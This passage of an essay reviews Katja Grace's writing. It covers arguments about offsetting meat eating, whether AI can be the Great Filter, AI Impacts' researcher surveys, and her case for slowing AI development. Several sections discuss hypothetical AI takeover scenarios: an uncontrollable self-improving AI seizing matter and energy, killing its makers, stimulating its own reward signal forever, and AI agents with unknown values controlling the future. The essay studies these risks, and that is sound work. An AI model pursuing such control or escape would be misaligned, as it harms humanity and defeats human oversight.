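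Another commenter agreed that many of Grace's assumptions were too extreme but thought the underlying argument was conservative. Chicken is much worse than most other meat, so the calculation exaggerates the benefit of giving up meat in general. Few people would say that a day of a farmed chicken's life is as bad as a day of human life is good. The commenter, whose family had some involvement in humane farming, also estimated the cost of a more direct remedy, paying extra to raise chickens whose lives are worth living. It came to one or two times the price of the chicken, or 15 to 30 per cent of the price of a chicken burrito, which is about one to two dollars on a $7 burrito.

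That is a few times more than Grace's figure for eggs, and close to the most she says she would often pay. So if you distrust charities that convert other people and want to fix the problem yourself, the decision about chicken is close. Doing the same for other animals costs far less.

All this assumes that people will make the trade. One sceptic had heard three people propose it but had seen none of them do it. Others replied with a few exceptions, including someone who had spent several months matching every euro spent on animal products with a euro for animal charities. Grace would say that people can choose to trade, and that failing to do so is a mistake like the friend's with the tins. She may be right, but someone who eats the chicken and never sends the money has not done more good elsewhere. She agrees that such a person should compare their own welfare with the animal's, and should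 probably eat the tofu.

In a later discussion on the same forum, someone imagined a medieval king who kicks people that get in his way and explains that a few kicks are negligible next to all his good works. He may be right, but he could do the good works without kicking anyone. A reply pointed out that not kicking people also saves time, whereas avoiding animal products can take quite a lot of it. Grace emphasises this kind of burden. She says every extra daily routine gets in the way of her thinking about more important things, though her mother seems to find that taking supplements takes almost no effort.

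Several people felt that avoiding harm is more reliable than causing it and paying for good elsewhere. One commenter imagined hating an ex-girlfriend enough to pay an assassin $6,000, and argued that by Grace's reasoning you could commit the murder yourself and give the $6,000 to SCI to save a life. Grace had left room for this reply, since her list of reasons why someone might still avoid meat includes thinking that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Almost everyone believes that about murder, but it is less clear that it settles whether to eat a quarter of a chicken, since most people accept small harms to others every time they drive.

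Abstaining is also less reliable than it looks, because it only helps if shops order less and farmers then raise fewer birds. Grace cites an estimate that buying one fewer chicken reduces production by only 0.3 of a chicken. Her own multiplier of 0.5 is more favourable to vegetarianism.

Grace's calculation covers only the suffering you prevent by buying less meat. She mentions that being vegetarian may also influence other people, but mostly sets this aside. Some commenters thought this influence was the best reason to be vegetarian, because refusing meat starts conversations about how farms treat animals, and those conversations may change what others eat. One commenter pointed out that, if the conversations are what matter, you only need to avoid meat in company. Another answered that lying to people about what you do is never sustainable, and that telling them you eat meat at home would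 not win many of them over.

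## AI on the blog, and the work that followed it

By 2010 many of the people Grace was arguing with thought AI was the thing most likely to end humanity. They feared an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself until nobody can control it, then uses all the matter and energy it can reach for its own goals. Grace pointed out that such an AI can't be the great filter, even if the filter lies ahead of us. The filter is whatever stops dead matter from giving rise to something that expands through space, and an AI that kills its makers and spreads from star to star has got past it. If other planets had often produced such AIs, we would either see the results or not be here to look.

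She made the point in "Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters", posted on 5 November 2010. (A light cone here is the region that something can reach without travelling faster than light.) Her post covers two kinds of disaster that can't be filters. Some, such as a collapse of the vacuum that destroys space itself, are so big that an earlier one within reach would have destroyed us too. Others, such as a hostile AI or a galaxy-wide totalitarian state, ruin the future without preventing expansion. Evidence for a late filter gives us no reason to expect either kind, so Grace concluded that people who accept SIA should worry less about AI relative to dangers that would leave the sky empty.

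In *SIA says AI is no big threat*, Grace argues that SIA also makes an AI explosion less likely in absolute terms. If we are about to cause one, we must be the first civilisation in roughly our past light cone to get this far, because an earlier one would already have converted our part of the universe. If we aren't, there could be many civilisations in our position. If you think the two cases are equally likely, and that the second contains a thousand civilisations like ours, SIA favours the second by a thousand to one, and your probability of an AI explosion drops from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The argument is less reassuring than the title suggests, because the same reasoning makes any expansion into space less likely, including peaceful expansion.

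Under SSA, the likelihood of an AI explosion depends on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, an explosion would create so many of them that we would be very unusual in coming before it, so we should strongly expect not to see one. If it includes only humans, the doomsday argument makes an AI explosion more likely, since one would cut human history short.

### Does the empty sky make AI safer?

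Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, develops a parenthetical remark by Hanson into a trade-off: the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead, the less you should think AI is the main danger, and vice versa. But Lewis grants that you can consistently believe that AI is the main danger and that more of the filter is behind us. For example, if a planet had a one-in-a-googol chance of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had a one-in-ten chance of surviving its own AI, the sky would be empty and we would still be in serious trouble.

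So a lot depends on SIA, as one LessWrong commenter illustrated with numbers. The commenter started with a 20 per cent chance that intelligence is common and visible, 5 per cent that it is common but invisible, 5 per cent that it often arises and destroys itself, and 70 per cent that it is rare. Looking at the sky eliminates the first possibility, which raises rare intelligence to 87.5 per cent and the other two to 6.25 per cent each. Applying SIA then eliminates rare intelligence and leaves the other two at 50 per cent each. Without SIA, you mostly learn that intelligence is rare, which tells you very little about what AI will do to the few who have it.

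Some readers objected that we might not see an expanding AI. If it travels at almost the speed of light, it arrives shortly after the first visible sign of it, so any civilisation that still exists will see nothing. But if such expansions were common, they would have taken most of the available space long ago, and most civilisations that saw an empty sky would have done so much earlier in the universe's history than we do. The fact that we see an empty sky this late is therefore evidence that such expansions are uncommon, even if we could not have seen one coming.

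An AI might also never leave its planet. It could, for example, kill everyone and then stimulate its own reward signal forever. But this explains the Great Filter only if it happens nearly every time, on every planet, whatever the AI's makers intended. Even an AI with no interest in space might send out probes to prevent anything from interfering with it.

People still suggest that AI is the filter. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact* presents artificial superintelligence as a possible bottleneck that stops most life from becoming spacefaring. Its author had already proposed the idea in the journal *Acta Astronautica*. This explanation works only if the AI also fails to become spacefaring. That could happen if armies handed their weapons to AI systems and the resulting war destroyed the computers too, but then war would be at least as much to blame as AI.

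Grace doesn't appear to have withdrawn the argument. A few years after making it, she linked to the light-cone post in a discussion of AI forecasting and said she remembered it well enough to endorse it. In *What is going on in the world* (2021), a list of competing stories about what matters most, she includes a great filter that is likely to kill us and "unlikely to be AI". Another story is that AI agents will control the future, and that the only thing about our time that will matter in the long run is which ones we create. She presents these as alternatives, so the list doesn't show how much she believed either.

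A statistician in the comments bet against the filter item, arguing that the number of civilisations we should expect is a product of many uncertain factors. On this view, a reasonable prior covers many orders of magnitude, and an unlucky factor in the past can easily explain why we see no other civilisations. Another reader pointed out that Grace was relying on anthropic reasoning, which gives less weight to those unlucky pasts. The statistician conceded that the objection did not address Grace's argument, but still doubted that this kind of reasoning works when each observer's evidence is unique.

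There is a decent reason to work on AI even if you accept all this. Plans for getting past a late filter face the same problem as Hanson's refuges, so our efforts are more likely to matter if the filter is behind us. In that case, the filter's existence is no reason to worry less about AI. It is unclear whether Grace reasoned this way, but AI became her main subject.

### AI Impacts and its surveys

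Grace and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, started AI Impacts in 2014. The project breaks large questions about the future of AI into smaller ones that people can look up or measure, and publishes the answers on reference pages that it can revise. A typical page presents many facts and a modest conclusion, whereas the filter argument used almost no facts about AI.

People disagree about whether AI will improve steadily or jump to far above human level, so AI Impacts looked for jumps in the history of other technologies. Across 37 trends, the researchers found ten events that each delivered, all at once, more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These included nuclear weapons, for explosive power per kilogram, and the Pyramid of Djoser, for the height of buildings. Large jumps do happen, but predicting one for AI requires a reason specific to AI.

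It is less clear how far such pages settle the big questions. In AXRP's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (2021), the interviewer asked Grace which of the project's outputs would be most useful to people trying to prevent a catastrophe. She chose a page that weighs arguments about whether AI progress might be fast around human level, because it was the closest the project had come to a higher-level conclusion.

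The surveys of AI researchers are much better known. The first, in 2016, went to people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. It produced the paper *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which Altmetric ranked as the sixteenth most discussed paper of 2017, according to the list of honours in *Media*, on Grace's website. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the third survey, in 2023, which covered six venues and had nearly eight times as many respondents as the first.

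| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance that machines beat humans at every task | Even chance that every occupation is automatable | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The fourth column concerns the date when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fifth concerns the date when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both assume that science continues without major disruption. The last column gives the probability respondents assigned to advanced AI having a long-run effect as bad as human extinction.

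The first date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. This is a good reason not to treat any of these dates as current.

The two sets of dates are also hard to reconcile. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every job. Yet in 2023 the respondents put these milestones 69 years apart. The answers about extinction have a similar problem. One group gave a median 5 per cent chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Another gave a median 10 per cent chance that this would happen *because humans can't control AI*, which can't be more likely because it is a special case of the first outcome.

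Critics have mostly questioned whether the respondents are representative. About 85 per cent of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and those who already worry about AI may be more likely to respond. The 2022 survey also gave each respondent only some of the questions, so the widely repeated claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction from losing control of AI was based on 162 answers.

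Grace and her co-authors replied that they had paid participants in 2023 and had limited what the invitation revealed about the survey's contents, so that worry about extinction would have less effect on who opened it. That answers part of the complaint, but people with strong views about the future of AI in general, whether unusually hopeful or unusually afraid, may still have been more likely to respond.

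The inconsistent answers seem to me a bigger methodological problem than the missing ones, because a perfect response rate would not fix them. Grace has never asked people to put much trust in the dates. *How well can we actually predict the future?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) lists forecasts from the first survey, such as AI driving trucks better than people by 2027 and writing bestsellers by 2049, and reports her view that such guesses are only weak evidence. The surveys are better evidence about what researchers think, and they show that serious worry about AI is not confined to a few outsiders.

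### The later blogs and the groupstruck

Grace also kept writing about subjects other than AI. Her Tumblr blog, Worldly Positions, was looser than Meteuphoric. In *Worldly Positions archive briefly with private drafts*, she picks out several posts, including one about the composition of the ego in a sandbox game and another on, among other things, the sincerity of old advertisements and why negativity seems deep. When she moved the archive to Substack, the site also published her unfinished drafts. She says the most embarrassing were at about the level of bad poetry.

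Grace built World Spirit Sock Puppet, a plain website, from free tools. Its newsletter edition, World Spirit Sock Stack, continues the old themes. In May 2024, for instance, she returned to the question about negativity in a post on why people find suffering deep.

Her 2021 essay "Beyond fire alarms: freeing the groupstruck" most clearly combines Meteuphoric's theme of social motives with her work on AI. People are groupstruck when they fail to act on a danger because they fear how acting would look to the others present. The essay responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for advanced AI.

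Yudkowsky relied on a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room through a vent while people filled in questionnaires. Of the people who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke. When three strangers sat together, somebody reported it in only 38 per cent of groups. Only 10 per cent of subjects reported it when they sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that fire alarms tell people little about a fire and mainly make it socially safe to leave. He expected that no event would do the same for AI until it was too late.

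Grace accepts that people get groupstruck but doubts that alarms are the cure. People often ignore real fire alarms, and they often escape fires without one. They have also acted on slower dangers, like damage to the ozone layer, without a single moment that made concern respectable. She thinks it is misleading to divide the future into a time before the alarm, when nobody can act, and a time after, when everybody can. Evidence can build up and embarrassment can wear off gradually. In the smoky room, one person standing up might have been enough.

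This is close to her advice about pretending to really try, where she also accepted that people care about appearances and asked what could be done with that. Events since 2021 mostly favour her side of the argument. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, although no event had proved the danger. Her own surveys may have helped a little, since a worried researcher could see from the median of 5 per cent that half the respondents gave a figure at least that high.

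### The case for slowing down

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard case for AI risk in three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad, and so the future will probably be bad. Grace then lists the gaps she sees in it. She argues that "goal-directed" could describe anything from a ruthless maximiser to a system that mostly does sensible things, and that economic pressure to build the second kind doesn't show that we will get the first. A small difference between an AI's values and ours might not be a disaster. She also notes that parts of the argument apply equally well to corporations, which have their own goals and abilities no single person has, but have not destroyed humanity so far.

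Four months later, in "Let's think about slowing down AI", she asked why people who did expect a disaster put so little effort into stopping anyone from building dangerous AI. Many of them seemed to think that trying was hopeless or slightly disreputable. The two essays are compatible, because someone can doubt that AI will kill everyone and still want its builders to slow down.

Grace listed technologies that people have slowed or abandoned, including human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and genetically modified food, in reply to people who thought slowing AI down was hopeless because nobody gives up a valuable technology. Another example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus. American regulators stopped human trials for about three decades, while the bacterium was killing some 500,000 people a year. She cites this as evidence that society restrains technology all the time,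 sometimes for poor reasons and with great harm.

The list shows that restraint is possible, but most of its items are weak comparisons for AI. No government expected to lose a war because it lacked human cloning, and few companies stood to earn hundreds of billions from it. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison. Treaties limited how many countries built them but came too late to stop the first few.

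Grace responds to the worry about rivals by arguing that AI need not be an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side is better off with the weapons whatever the other does. That doesn't necessarily hold if the weapon may also kill its owner. Suppose a rival's AI would have a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, and yours a 40 per cent chance because you are more careful. If somebody is certain to build it, you should try to build it first. But if your holding back creates a 25 per cent chance that nobody builds it, the risk falls to 37.5 per cent, and you should hold back. The same is true whenever that chance is above 20 per cent.

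This example counts only the risk of extinction. Someone who also fears living under the rival's AI would need to think mutual restraint more likely before stopping. Still, the example shows that the decision depends heavily on a guess about what the other side will do, and that people who announce that the race is inevitable make it more likely. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Grace compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but each person is tempted to sprint in case somebody else does.

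The people building AI who answered the 2023 survey disagreed about what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose something slower than the current speed, 38 per cent chose something faster, and the rest chose the current speed, so neither slowing down nor speeding up had majority support.

In August 2024 AI Impacts published "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk", with counterarguments to each and polls on which arguments readers found most compelling. Its format is similar to Grace's old post on cryonics and hostile wives, but tidier. One argument is that AI may help some people bring about a future that most others would find terrible. The counterargument is that anything that gives people power does this, so the argument doesn't show that AI is especially dangerous.

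Her newsletter pieces are more personal. In June 2024 Grace wondered why people can be so relaxed about AI futures that stop short of extinction. She suspected the same people would be indignant if a tech company forced them to move to New York, and would want guarantees about many specific things in their lives, however much richer New York is. The newsletter's three posts from the first half of 2025 were about other subjects.

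Grace returned to the danger in April 2026, and now explains it through two changes, each with two parts. The first is that AI industrialises thinking. Useful thought used to arise naturally in human brains, which made it scarce but also widely distributed, because everyone is born with one brain and even employees keep some of their thinking for their own interests. AI can produce far more of it, and whoever owns the output could use it against people who have only their own brains.

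The second change is "new guys", her gender-neutral term for agents that have aims and act on them. Until now the only way to make one that mattered strategically was to have a child, which limits how fast their number can grow and ensures they have a lot in common with the rest of us. Companies can make huge numbers of AI agents, and have good commercial reasons to, without knowing what the agents value.

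Grace doesn't think any of the four parts would probably be an extinction risk alone, and she thinks a large supply of cheap thinking would be "actively great" by itself. The danger she sees is that the newcomers will control most of the new thinking. But she moves rather quickly from not knowing what they value to saying that their values won't support a long and flourishing human future. Her own 2022 essay contains the obvious objection that their values might turn out to be close enough. The great filter doesn't come up.
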